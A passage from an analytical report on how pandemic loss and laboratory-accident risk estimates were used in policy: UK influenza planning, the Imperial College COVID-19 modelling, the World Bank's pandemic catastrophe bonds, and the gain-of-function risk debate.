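Ignorance of the danger does not explain the slow response either. According to Mediaite, another White House adviser, Peter Navarro, wrote a memorandum on 29 January warning of mass deaths and trillions of dollars in losses from the new virus. His warning about the actual outbreak did not persuade Trump's other economic advisers, so a general estimate for influenza was unlikely to persuade them.

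The study was also a poor guide to what officials needed in 2020. It skipped over tests, masks, contact tracing and other ways to delay infections until a vaccine arrives, as the economics blog Conversable Economist (2021) pointed out. In the council's model, a vaccine that comes more than 39 weeks after the outbreak begins has no value because the pandemic is already over. COVID-19 vaccines took about a year and were still very valuable, partly because people had spent that year avoiding infection.

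### Britain's top-ranked risk

From 2005 until COVID-19 arrived, the British government's risk assessments consistently ranked pandemic influenza first among civil emergencies. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) describes what this ranking led to. Baroness Hallett, a former judge, chairs the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic and could compel officials to give evidence.

When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, officials told him on his first day that pandemic influenza was the government's highest risk. They put its likelihood at 3 per cent a year, based on the three pandemics of the twentieth century, and they put deaths in a "reasonable worst case" at 750,000. The 3 per cent covers any influenza pandemic, including mild ones, so multiplying it by 750,000 would greatly overstate the expected annual loss. In her review of the response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, Deirdre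 Hine had worried that people would mistake worst cases for predictions.

The assessments also had a scenario for a new infectious disease other than influenza. Officials based it on the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease that did not spread widely in Britain.

| Assessment | Deaths, pandemic influenza | Deaths, other new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
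| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

COVID-19 killed about 230,000 people in the UK, more than 1,000 times the 2019 planning figure for deaths from a new disease other than influenza. The government's expert committee on dangerous pathogens had warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond a SARS-sized event, and the planners used a small number in place of the missing estimate.

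The ranking led the government to write a pandemic influenza strategy in 2011, hold exercises and keep the subject in ministerial briefings. In 2019, many people in Britain and abroad believed that the country was among the best prepared in the world. Hallett concluded that it had prepared for the wrong pandemic, and that the government virtually abandoned the 2011 strategy when the next pandemic came. Because planners treated influenza as representative of every pandemic, they gave little thought to the different skills and equipment another disease might require. For years, official documents referred to a national contingency plan for SARS. Hallett asked the government for it, received no UK-wide plan, and was not satisfied that one had ever existed.

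The more serious failure, in Hallett's account, was that planners treated the deaths in the scenario as inevitable. They knew that hundreds of thousands of people could die, but they concentrated on coping with the casualties, for example by managing hospitals and bodies, instead of asking how to prevent deaths by stopping the disease from spreading. They did not plan a system of testing, tracing and isolation that the country could scale up, or consider the damage that an emergency response might do.

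Officials sometimes copied the estimate without analysing it. The risk assessment that the Scottish government published in 2018 was essentially the UK one with Scottish population figures. Hallett recommended considering several scenarios instead of one worst case. The UK government says it has strengthened its national risk assessment since the inquiry and sought more challenge from outside experts.

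### The Imperial College report

On 16 March 2020, Imperial College London's COVID-19 Response Team, led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*. The team estimated that 510,000 people would die in Great Britain with no control measures and no change in people's behaviour. Milder measures, intended to slow the epidemic without stopping it, would reduce deaths only to around 250,000, and hospitals would still be overwhelmed. The same day, the government advised people to restrict their contacts, and it imposed a mandatory lockdown on 23 March.

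Ministers had received much the same number two weeks before the report, though the sequence of events makes the report look decisive and it is often remembered that way. The government's modelling committee, on which Ferguson sat, produced a report on 2 March that warned of more than 500,000 deaths, according to the Reuters journalists Grey and MacAskill. The inquiry's evidence also includes a paper on the timing of restrictions, dated 6 March, that Ferguson's group wrote for the government, and a document on the national strategy that Ben Warner, an adviser in the prime minister's office, was writing by 13 March.

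The model's key input, an estimate of the share of infected people who die, was even older. In a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Ferguson recalled that the group first published its estimate on 11 February, while the official committee did not report one until after 1 March. Ferguson blamed the committee's rule that several independent groups must produce comparable estimates. Ferguson has an interest in saying so, but the dates support the complaint that the government was slow to receive an existing estimate.

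The projection of 510,000 deaths was also lower than the 820,000 in the previous year's influenza scenario, which had led nobody to plan a lockdown. In March, the evidence about the alternatives changed. If the milder strategy would still leave 250,000 dead and hospitals overwhelmed, the government could no longer defend it as the way to protect the health service. The comparison between strategies was probably more influential than the headline figure.

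Had the models given 51,000 deaths instead of 510,000, the government would very likely not have ordered people to stay at home, so the estimate passes the tenfold test. The credit belongs to the modelling as a whole, including the work that the committee had seen before 16 March. Events in Italy, where hospitals were already failing to cope, are another possible explanation for the order, and nobody can separate their effect from that of the models.

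Timing mattered as much as the estimated losses. Ferguson now thinks the epidemic was doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March, which would mean infections more than tripled in a week. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, the inquiry's second report concluded that a mandatory lockdown a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by about 23,000. The BMA's *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds* reports that this was 48 per cent of first-wave deaths and that earlier restrictions might have shortened the lockdown or made it unnecessary.

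The 23,000 estimate also comes from modelling by Ferguson's team, so one group's models informed both the decision and the official judgement on it. In *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, Johnston (2026) reports Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson's objection that the inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact. UnHerd (2025) cited a review which found that lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by only about 3 per cent on average. Infections were tripling every week, so acting earlier could plausibly have had a large effect. It is less clear how much of the later decline the legal order caused, since people had already begun to avoid each other after 16 March. That uncertainty affects the 23,000 estimate more than the case for acting in March.

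### Preparedness after COVID-19

If losses determined budgets, spending on preparedness should have risen sharply after 2020. Governments did spend on the emergency itself. Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines, cost about $18 billion, and the Conversable Economist suggested it might have the highest ratio of benefits to costs of any government programme ever.

In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending about $65 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for the next pandemic, and its fiscal 2023 budget request included $88 billion over five years. Congress did not fund either plan. The larger request came to less than $18 billion a year, roughly the cost of Operation Warp Speed.

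International funding also fell short of the estimated need. In 2022 the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that the world needed to spend about $31 billion a year on preparedness, including about $10.5 billion in additional international funding. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since that year, pays for laboratories, disease surveillance and health workers in poorer countries. Early pledges to the fund totaled about $2 billion, about a fifth of the additional international funding needed for one year.

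By Fan and colleagues' estimate, spending $31 billion a year on pandemic preparedness would pay for itself if it prevented about 5 per cent of the expected loss from influenza alone. If their estimate were ten times too high, the spending would have to prevent more than half of that loss. The size of the estimate therefore matters a good deal to the economic argument, and a careful finance ministry would want to know how much loss each programme prevents. But the gap between need and funding was not the result of legislators calculating a smaller loss.

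In April 2026 Representative Rick Larsen and five other Democrats introduced the *Protecting America from Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza Act of 2026* in the U.S. House of Representatives. Its findings cite the Trump administration's 2019 estimate of $3.79 trillion and an estimated $16 trillion cost for COVID-19, more than four times as much. The bill would authorize $335 million a year for pandemic influenza from 2027 to 2031. That is $29 million more than the Trump administration requested before the pandemic, but less than half of what the government's own planners said they needed in 2019. Even if the bill passes, Congress would have to appropriate the money separately.

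The estimate by Fan and colleagues was at most used conceptually, to compare pandemics with other global risks, and had no visible use in a budget. The White House figure was used symbolically in the case for the 2019 vaccine order and in later requests for money, but not in the administration's first response to COVID-19. Britain's risk ranking was used instrumentally in choosing influenza as the basis for planning, but not in deciding to build the means to stop an epidemic. British ministers used the modelling they received in March 2020 instrumentally in deciding to impose restrictions. The published Imperial report probably added urgency and public justification to a change of policy that had already begun.

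## The World Bank's model-based pandemic insurance

Most pandemic loss estimates made before COVID-19 did not require governments to act. In 2017 the World Bank tried something more binding by buying insurance against outbreaks in poor countries. The price was based on simulated outbreaks, and the contract specified exactly when investors would have to pay.

### How a catastrophe bond works

Investors who buy an ordinary bond lend money, collect interest and get their money back on a set date. A catastrophe bond works the same way unless a defined disaster happens before that date, in which case the investors lose some or all of their money and the issuer can spend it on the damage. Insurers have used these bonds for decades to help cover hurricanes and earthquakes.

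In a hypothetical example, an insurer sells $100 million of bonds that investors will lose if a hurricane above a certain wind speed hits a certain coast. Few investors can judge that risk, so a specialist firm models it. If such a hurricane strikes in 2 per cent of simulated years, the expected annual loss is $2 million. Investors will want more than that in extra interest, perhaps $4 million a year, because they might lose their whole investment and the model might be wrong.

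Many of these bonds can pay out very quickly because payment depends on a measurement, such as wind speed, and nobody has to assess the actual losses first. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, a Caribbean insurance fund announced payments within hours because its trigger was the quake's magnitude, according to the Center for Global Development's *A Good Idea Executed Badly*.

### The facility and its model

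The 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa killed more than 11,000 people, and international aid came late. *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (Alloway, 2020) reports that Jim Yong Kim, a doctor who was then president of the World Bank, told staff to find ways of raising money as early as possible in an outbreak. They designed the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF), which the World Bank (2017) predicted at its launch could save millions of lives.

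The facility had an insurance window and a smaller cash window. The insurance window covered large outbreaks that crossed borders, through $320 million of bonds and $105 million of swaps, contracts under which insurers would pay on the same terms as the bonds. The cash window held donations that a committee could release at its discretion. Germany, Japan, Australia and the International Development Association (IDA), the Bank's fund for the poorest countries, provided money. The countries eligible for payouts paid no premiums.

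AIR Worldwide was the only modeller. Its figures also underlie the $570 billion estimate of yearly influenza losses. *The AIR Pandemic Model* describes a catalogue of 500,000 simulated years containing nearly a million outbreaks. Each outbreak has its own starting place, deadliness and ease of spread. The model tracks how many people are susceptible, exposed, infectious or no longer infectious, and simulates their commuting and air travel. It also accounts for vaccines, antiviral drugs and travel restrictions.

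Analysts can check each simulated outbreak against a contract's conditions and count the years in which investors would have to pay. In a catalogue of this size, a 4.92 per cent annual chance corresponds to about 24,600 such years. Despite its apparent precision, the figure rested on little real history. The only severe new coronavirus outbreaks AIR could cite were SARS in 2003 and MERS from 2012, so the chance of a coronavirus payout must have depended heavily on the modellers' assumptions.

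The insurance came in two classes. Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*, an entry in a trade publication's directory of catastrophe bonds, gives the modelled risks and the prices:

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases | Pandemic influenza, coronaviruses | Ebola and related viruses, coronaviruses, Lassa, Rift Valley and Crimean-Congo fevers |
| Bonds and swaps | $275 million | $150 million |
| Modelled chance of a payout, per year | 4.92 per cent | 9.44 per cent |
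| Expected annual loss | 3.57 per cent | 7.74 per cent |
| Price per year | 6.9 per cent | 11.5 per cent |

On these figures the expected annual loss for both classes together was about $21 million, or $64 million over the three years of cover. Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums, so the expected payout was about 60 cents per dollar of premium. Demand for the bonds also affected the price, and was so strong that the Bank paid less than the 12.25 to 13 per cent first suggested for Class B.

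### Seven conditions

The prospectus ran to 386 pages. Meenan, in *The future of pandemic financing*, counts seven conditions that an outbreak had to meet at the same time. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists six for coronaviruses. According to Euromoney's *When will coronavirus Covid-19 trigger the World Bank's pandemic bond*, the Bank confirmed in March 2020 that the outbreak must also affect at least one country eligible to borrow from it.

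| Condition | Requirement for a coronavirus | When COVID-19 met it |
|---|---|---|
| Place | At least one borrower country affected | From the start, in China |
| Cases | 250 or more | By 26 February 2020 |
| Deaths | 250 or more in borrower countries | By 26 February |
| Spread | At least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries | Around the end of February |
| Confirmation | More than 20 per cent of cases confirmed | By the first calculation, on 9 April |
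| Waiting period | 12 weeks from the start of the outbreak | 24 March |
| Growth | Cases rising exponentially in borrower countries | 31 March, reported on 16 April |

Class A had stricter severity requirements than Class B.

The conditions had already blocked one payout. From 2018 to 2020 an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo killed almost 2,300 people. By June 2019 the death toll was high enough for a $57 million payout, 60 per cent of the Class B bondholders' money. But the contract also required 20 deaths in a second country, and only a few people had died in neighbouring Uganda, so the investors kept their money. The cash window supplied $61.4 million for this epidemic and a smaller one before it.

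Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan (2025) defend the trigger on this point in *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*. The PEF covered epidemics that spread to several countries, and they think critics should have challenged that choice instead of the trigger's details. This is fair to the engineers, but it implies that the Bank had bought insurance against the wrong kind of event for Congo.

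### COVID-19, date by date

Under the contract, the outbreak began on 31 December 2019, when China reported it to the World Health Organization (WHO). By the end of February, cases and deaths had met the contract's thresholds, and Iran had reported 26 deaths. Investors expected to lose money, and on 2 March some pricing sheets showed bids as low as 5 cents on the dollar for the riskier bonds.

The insurance could not pay out until the 12-week waiting period ended on 24 March. Zhu, a critic of the design, notes that cases outside China had risen 13-fold in two weeks of early March, before then.

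On 9 April AIR reported that the outbreak had failed the growth test, which required exponential growth across all the borrower countries combined. COVID-19 had by then killed about 100,000 people worldwide. The borrower countries included China, where the epidemic had slowed sharply after mid-February, and its falling numbers offset the rise elsewhere. *Growth Rate of Eligible Coronavirus Cases Is the Last Hurdle*, from the credit rating agency DBRS Morningstar, predicted that the bonds would trigger only in late May, when the 12-week window would exclude most of China's slowdown.

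AIR ran the calculation again with data for 31 March to 13 April, and this time it found enough growth. Its report was dated 16 April, 107 days after the start of the outbreak. Class B investors lost their entire $150 million. Class A investors lost 16.67 per cent, or $45.84 million, the most they could lose from a coronavirus. The total payout was $195.84 million.

On 27 April the facility's steering body divided this among 64 countries, giving each between $1 million and $15 million. The money did not start arriving until mid-May, according to *World Bank abandons pandemic bond instrument after disastrous Covid-19 response* (2020) by the Bretton Woods Project, a campaign group. The transfers were not complete until 30 September.

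The World Bank points out that IDA countries had reported only 4,653 cases, 0.62 per cent of the world total, when the outbreak met the last condition. Meenan replies that the spread of those cases across 59 countries was a clear sign of a severe crisis. The count may also have been low because poor countries could do little testing.

### Was it worth the premiums?

Donors received $1.83 for every dollar of premium. This counts in the PEF's favour, but it only shows that a pandemic happened during the three years of cover. A better test is whether buying the cover made sense beforehand, and there is a strong case that it did not. Lawrence Summers, a co-author of the $570 billion estimate, called the scheme "a dumb idea" in a 2020 email and compared it to insuring a toaster. He thought pandemic risk was enormous but saw no need for the World Bank to insure against a loss this small.

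The Center for Global Development made the same point using the Bank's accounts. The Bank could borrow cheaply, and in eight of the previous nine years its spending had changed by more than the whole sum insured. It could also advance money to countries and have the insurance repay it later, in which case the insurance would protect the Bank, which did not need protection.

Clarke (2020), in *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back*, gives the best reply. Donors can break their promises in a crisis, as the United States did that year when it suspended its contributions to the WHO, whereas investors have already handed over the money. Clarke adds that the Bank's existing crisis fund had taken an average of 398 days to release any money. But in 2020 the insurance money arrived after the Bank's new emergency health loans, which began to reach countries in April, according to the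 Bank's own evaluators. They called the PEF grants small and slow, though they praised the flexibility to fund United Nations agencies, which received more than 60 per cent of the grants.

Even a prompt payment would have been small next to the $160 billion the Bank planned to spend on COVID-19 over 15 months, which was about 800 times the payout. Speed could have mattered much more in a small outbreak. The WHO estimated that the monthly cost of an effective response to the 2014 Ebola epidemic rose from $5 million in the first month to $490 million about four months later. The PEF needed more than 14 weeks to release any insurance money for a coronavirus, about as long as the Ebola response took to become that expensive.

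### Why an insurable event had to be a late one

Investors need the payout to depend on an event whose probability a modeller can estimate and whose occurrence nobody can dispute. The Bank chose counts of cases and deaths, which become reliable only once many people are ill. A WHO declaration of an emergency comes sooner, but it depends on expert judgement and politics, so a model cannot easily predict it. Investors would probably charge more to cover that uncertainty.

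Cost was another reason to keep the payout conditions strict. The donors' premiums of about $36 million a year bought $425 million of cover. If looser conditions had made the expected payout rate four times higher, the same premiums would have bought only about $106 million at the same mark-up. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, told Alloway that the triggers had to be late and complex to make a payout less likely.

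The growth test is harder to explain. Meenan suspects it helped keep premiums down but doubts that investors asked for it, because a calculation they could not easily follow might have led them to charge more. Madhav and colleagues suggest it may have served to show that an outbreak was still getting worse, so that the money would still be useful when it arrived. The test also made the payout sensitive to small differences in the data. Meenan thinks slightly different case reports could easily have meant no payout.

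Once the contract was signed, nobody had any discretion over the insurance money. AIR's findings were final and binding on both sides, according to Gulf Times' *Deadly virus fails to trigger World Bank's pandemic bonds*. The Bank could not release the money on 9 April, when the need was obvious, and the investors could not keep it a week later. Few other risk estimates have had this much force. But the contract defined a pandemic as a severe outbreak in several countries that was still growing after 12 weeks, whereas Kim had promised money "with the first case". The PEF's conditions required hundreds of people to have died, unlike the asteroid network's 1 per cent threshold, which prompts a warning about a possible future impact.

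### Closure and newer advice

The World Bank had planned to sell an improved version around May 2020. In July a spokesperson told the *Financial Times* that there were "no plans for a PEF 2.0", as KFF's *World Bank ditches second round of pandemic bonds* reports. The bonds and swaps matured that month, and the facility closed on 30 April 2021. A new sale would have been difficult anyway. Investors like catastrophe bonds partly because hurricanes do not usually bring down stock markets, but the pandemic did. One fund manager told Alloway that his firm would probably have bought a new series if it had excluded COVID-19. The Bank still uses the method for other hazards, and priced a catastrophe bond for Jamaica in May 2026 (World Bank, 2026).

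Madhav and colleagues advise designers to make a trigger simple, transparent, objective, verifiable and agreed in advance. They judge that the PEF fell short mainly on simplicity, transparency and ease of verification. They recommend that all parties first agree which past and simulated epidemics should and should not lead to a payout, then test a draft trigger against them. They also want a cash window for cases the trigger misses. Testing the PEF's draft trigger against a long epidemic inside one country would have exposed the problem that arose in Congo.

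Other designs trade some certainty for speed. The vaccine alliance Gavi launched a $500 million fund in 2024 that relies on WHO assessments and a committee's decision. It can act early on almost any disease, but countries cannot easily predict which outbreaks will qualify. *Financial Resilience to Pandemics through Social Reinsurance* (Boado-Penas, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes a guaranteed payment at the onset, with later payments depending on how fast infections spread compared with a benchmark. This design would discourage governments from letting an outbreak grow to collect more. The paper does not work out a market price, so it is unclear whether investors would accept the early trigger at a cost donors could afford.

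AIR's estimates were used instrumentally to price the bonds and swaps. If they had been ten times higher, they would have implied that Class B investors would lose 77 per cent of their money each year, and no one could have sold that as insurance. The contract's thresholds were used instrumentally to withhold insurance money from Congo and to release $195.84 million for COVID-19. The Bank's claim that the PEF could have mobilised about $100 million against Ebola by July 2014 was used symbolically to promote the scheme.

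## Risk estimates for laboratory work on dangerous pathogens

A laboratory accident could also start a pandemic. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) counts more than 50 documented accidental exposures to high-consequence pathogens between 1975 and 2016, including laboratory outbreaks of SARS in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. None of them started a pandemic. Concern grew in 2012, when two research groups published experiments in which altered strains of H5N1 bird flu, which rarely passes between people, spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters hoped the results would help health agencies recognise dangerous strains in nature. Critics asked how likely such a strain was to escape and how many people it would kill.

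### Two estimates from the same accident records

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, who directed a centre for health security, estimated the risk that such research would cause a pandemic. US accident records showed 4 staff infections over about 2,044 laboratory-years at the second-highest containment level, or about 0.2 per cent per laboratory-year. Simple models gave a 5 to 60 per cent chance that one infected worker would start a global spread. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does this work.

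To estimate deaths, they assumed that a pandemic would infect 24 to 38 per cent of humanity, as past influenza pandemics had, and kill between 1 and 60 per cent of those infected. The upper figure is close to the death rate among recorded human cases of H5N1. They arrived at an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. The top of that range is about twice the number of deaths per year that Fan and colleagues expected from all severe influenza pandemics.

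The article gives the smallest pandemic as 2 million deaths, apparently by mistake, since its inputs give about 17 million. The error doesn't affect the result, because the expected loss of 2,000 lives follows from the larger number. Most of the 700-fold range comes from the death rate, which nobody can know before a new strain has infected people.

Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative and gave reasons why it might be too high or too low. For example, most such work takes place in laboratories with extra safeguards, but some countries have looser standards than the United States. They invited others to challenge the numbers.

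Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam whose group had done one of the two ferret experiments, did so six weeks later. Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, started from the same US records and reduced the risk step by step to account for his laboratory's precautions. He concluded that an infection that spread beyond the laboratory would happen less than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million, and the gap breaks down as follows:

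| Fouchier's change | Risk falls by a factor of | Reply from Lipsitch and Inglesby |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only infections with viruses (none), per worker, for ten workers | 14 | A short record without infections does not show a low rate |
| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | Arbitrary figure |
| Vaccinated staff | 3 | Accident records already reflect vaccination for many pathogens |
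| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | Accident records already reflect prompt treatment |
| Treated workers give off less virus | 100 | 5 to 8 at best |
| Quarantine after exposure | 100 | Arbitrary, and assumes that someone notices the exposure |
| Strains spread less well in people | 2 | Contradicts the reason for the experiments |

Three round numbers, one factor of 10 and two of 100, account for most of the gap. Without them, Fouchier's estimate would be about once in 330,000 years. Fouchier admitted that the size of the first factor "is not known" and left a better figure to the assessment the US government was planning.

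Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, also objected to the starting point. When no events have been recorded, a standard statistical rule puts the highest plausible rate at 3 divided by the number of observations. For 2,044 laboratory-years, that is 0.15 per cent per laboratory-year, almost the same as the rate Fouchier wanted to replace.

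Their best objection is that the steps depend on one another. In three accidents that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had recently reported, staff moved dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory because they believed it was harmless. The original laboratory's cabinets, vaccines and quarantine rules do not protect a worker in another building, so one mistake removes most of Fouchier's protections at once, like the shared power supply in the invented installation. Suppose that 1 infection in 100 happened this way. With Fouchier's own starting rate, this route alone could lead to spread about once in 2.3 million years, roughly 14,000 times as often as his overall estimate of once in 33 billion years. The risk would still be small for one laboratory, but his estimate would cover only the accidents that his safeguards were built for.

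Fouchier also argued that strains adapted to ferrets would probably be milder and less contagious in humans. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that this argument weakens the case for the research. If only a quarter of the strains were dangerous to people, they wrote, the risk would fall by three-quarters but still be very high, and three out of four warnings based on the experiments would be false. They also quoted Fouchier's earlier description of his virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

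Fouchier's comparison with nature is harder to dismiss. Influenza pandemics have arisen naturally about every 30 years, or about 3 per cent per year. According to *Modeling the effects*, 14 laboratories were working on bird flu viruses modified to spread between mammals as of 2017. Even at Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate, that many laboratories would add only about 0.14 to 1.4 per cent per year, but this is up to 40 per cent of the natural risk, a large addition for one small field of research.

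### The funding pause and the commissioned assessment

In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. Such work is often called gain-of-function research. The pause affected about 18 projects of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and was meant to last until the government had a new policy.

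Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate cannot have caused the pause, because their article, which supported it, came out two months later. Lipsitch and Galvani had argued in May 2014, in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, that even a moderate programme of such research would put many lives at risk. The CDC's accidents became public the same year and probably did more to alarm officials, though both may have contributed to the pause.

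The estimate could still influence the government's next steps. In November 2014 the two men submitted their article to the government's biosecurity advisory board (NSABB, *Combined Public Comment Nov 2014*, 2014). They mainly asked for a quantitative assessment by people with no stake in the result. NIH then hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits, and commissioned a separate ethical analysis. But the announcement of the pause had already promised an assessment, so the article may have affected only the form the assessment took.

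*Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016), a set of slides by the study's leader, divides Gryphon's eight-month study into three parts. Gryphon quantified the risk of accidents, treated theft and deliberate misuse only "semi-quantitatively", and assessed benefits separately. The study could not calculate whether a given experiment was worth its risk, because a score for misuse cannot be added to a probability of accident, and neither can be subtracted from a list of benefits.

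Gryphon estimated how much working with modified strains would add to the risk of working with natural ones. A funder can use this comparison to identify the most worrying experiments, but not to decide whether the risk of working with the natural strains is acceptable.

The study still led to an absolute figure. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) reports that Gryphon's work suggests a 0.002 to 0.1 per cent chance per year that an accident in US research of this kind would cause a global pandemic. The paper doubles this to include misuse, which Gryphon judged about as serious a danger, and multiplies it by four, assuming that three-quarters of the research takes place abroad. That gives 0.016 to 0.8 per cent per year. Gryphon's estimate for the whole United States is no higher than Lipsitch and Inglesby's for a single laboratory. But even its low end, 0.002 per cent,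 is more than 600,000 times Fouchier's figure, which covers one unusually well-protected laboratory.

The study was hard to use or even to check. Lynn Klotz, a critic of the research, had less than a month to respond to about 1,000 pages and commented on only one chapter (Klotz 2015, *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*). The advisory board, NSABB, issued its *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain of Function Research* in May 2016 and described them as "informed" by the study.

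### Rules without a probability

In 2017 the White House issued guidance on reviewing research that might create potential pandemic pathogens. The health department adopted a review process, and NIH lifted the pause that December. Reviewers had to judge whether a pathogen was "likely" to spread widely and whether the benefits justified the risks. The guidance set no probability threshold for "likely".

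A broader policy followed in 2024 and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order telling officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. At the signing, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya argued that such research does not protect people from pandemics and might cause one by accident, Reason (2025) reports. He did not give a numerical estimate of the risk. The government released the new policy on 28 July 2026, almost 11 months after the deadline.

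*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Proposals that might fall into that category need a risk-benefit assessment and review by an independent body. The previous rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new ones are based on the possible consequences of the research, as Cobb (2026) points out in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, an update for a federation of scientific societies.

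The policy sets numbers for procedure and enforcement, but not for the probability of harm. The review body should decide within 90 days, it may audit up to 25 per cent of the declarations in which researchers say that their work is not covered, and violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. Research has the "potential" for a dangerous outcome if experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood"; a possible but "highly unlikely" outcome doesn't count. The policy doesn't translate either phrase into a number, and it cites no risk estimate.

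These phrases concern whether an experiment will produce a more dangerous agent, whereas Lipsitch, Fouchier and Gryphon tried to estimate the chance that an agent will escape and spread. Cutting its accident rate by a factor of 1,000 would not exempt a laboratory from the ban, and a tenfold change in any of the published estimates would make no difference to a proposal that falls under it.

There is a reasonable case for leaving numbers out of the policy, because Lipsitch and Fouchier could have applied a maximum probability of 1 in a million per year to the same laboratory and reached opposite answers. But reviewers can also disagree about how to apply a standard written in words. Two reviewers may agree that the best estimate is a 2 per cent chance, yet only one may call it trivial. A numerical limit would at least make that difference visible.

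### The laboratory that had to wait for its money

Congress gave risk estimates a more direct role in the case of the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility, a laboratory for dangerous animal diseases. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wanted it to replace an ageing laboratory on Plum Island, off New York, and in January 2009 chose a site in Manhattan, Kansas. The new laboratory would work partly on foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely infects people but spreads very quickly among cattle and pigs. The United States has been free of the disease since 1929, and about 10 per cent of the country's cattle live within 200 miles of the site.

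The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) analysis of the risks. In response, Congress used its homeland security budget for fiscal 2010 to bar DHS from committing construction money until it had completed a risk assessment of the site and the National Research Council had reviewed it. Congress therefore first held back the money because of doubts about an analysis, before anyone had published an alarming probability.

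DHS finished the assessment in June 2010 and described the risk as "extremely low". The National Research Council's *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2010) used the department's own figures to add up the risk over the facility's expected 50 years of operation, which DHS had not done. It found a nearly 70 per cent chance that escaped virus would cause an infection outside the laboratory, with economic damage of $9 billion to $50 billion. The reviewers thought the true risk could well be higher.

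A 70 per cent chance over 50 years equals about 2.4 per cent per year, if the risk is constant. On these figures the expected annual loss was roughly $200 million to $1.2 billion.

In 2011 Congress again withheld the money. It required a revised assessment that corrected the faults in the first, showed how to "significantly reduce risks" and estimated the overall risk over 50 years. The last requirement closely matches the reviewers' main correction. The law refers to their evaluation but not to the 70 per cent figure. KBIA, a public radio station, reported that the figure was the reason for the new requirement. In March 2012 Chairman Aderholt told a House subcommittee that $90 million remained unused while the review went on (Aderholt 2012, *Chairman Aderholt Opening Statement*). The administration was also reassessing its plans for the facility, so the risk estimate may not have been the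 only cause of the delay.

### Redesign and changed assumptions

The revised assessment of February 2012 put the chance of an accidental release over 50 years at 0.11 per cent, or 1 in 46,000 per year. The estimated annual risk had fallen by a factor of about 1,100 in less than two years. The fall would be even larger in a like-for-like comparison, because the old figure was for an infection outside the laboratory, while the new one was for any release, whether or not it infected an animal.

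The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) reviewed the new risk estimate when the design was 65 per cent complete. The reviewers thought the plans sound and wrote that the improvements "may explain some" of the reduction in estimated risk. They did not say how much, and they had no mandate to produce their own estimate.

Two things suggest that redesign was the smaller part. First, DHS did not clearly incorporate its design changes into the calculation. The building was now stronger against tornadoes, for example, but the assessment still treated any wind above a certain speed as releasing all of the virus available for release. Second, the 70 per cent came from two scenarios, a worker without respiratory protection and contaminated items leaving the building, and a better structure does little to stop either.

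In 2010 both DHS and its reviewers considered human error the most likely cause of a release, but the 2012 assessment estimated that earthquakes and tornadoes were about 20 times more likely to cause one than daily operations. Ron Trewyn, the vice president for research at Kansas State University, where the laboratory was to be built, told KBIA that the risk without those natural hazards was 0.008 per cent. This implies that the estimated annual risk from the laboratory's ordinary work had fallen by a factor of about 15,000.

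According to the 2012 reviewers, the assessment assumed in at least one case, with little justification, that workers would make errors several times less often than similarly skilled people in similar facilities. It also underestimated the amount of infectious material and treated all events as independent. It sometimes used the lowest available value when other data suggested a higher risk. The analysts nevertheless described their inputs as conservative.

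These small biases compound when analysts multiply the inputs. If each of three inputs is ten times too low, the product is 1,000 times too low, an error nearly as large as the drop from the first annual estimate to the second. Fouchier's calculation has the same structure, with seven successive reductions that he too called conservative.

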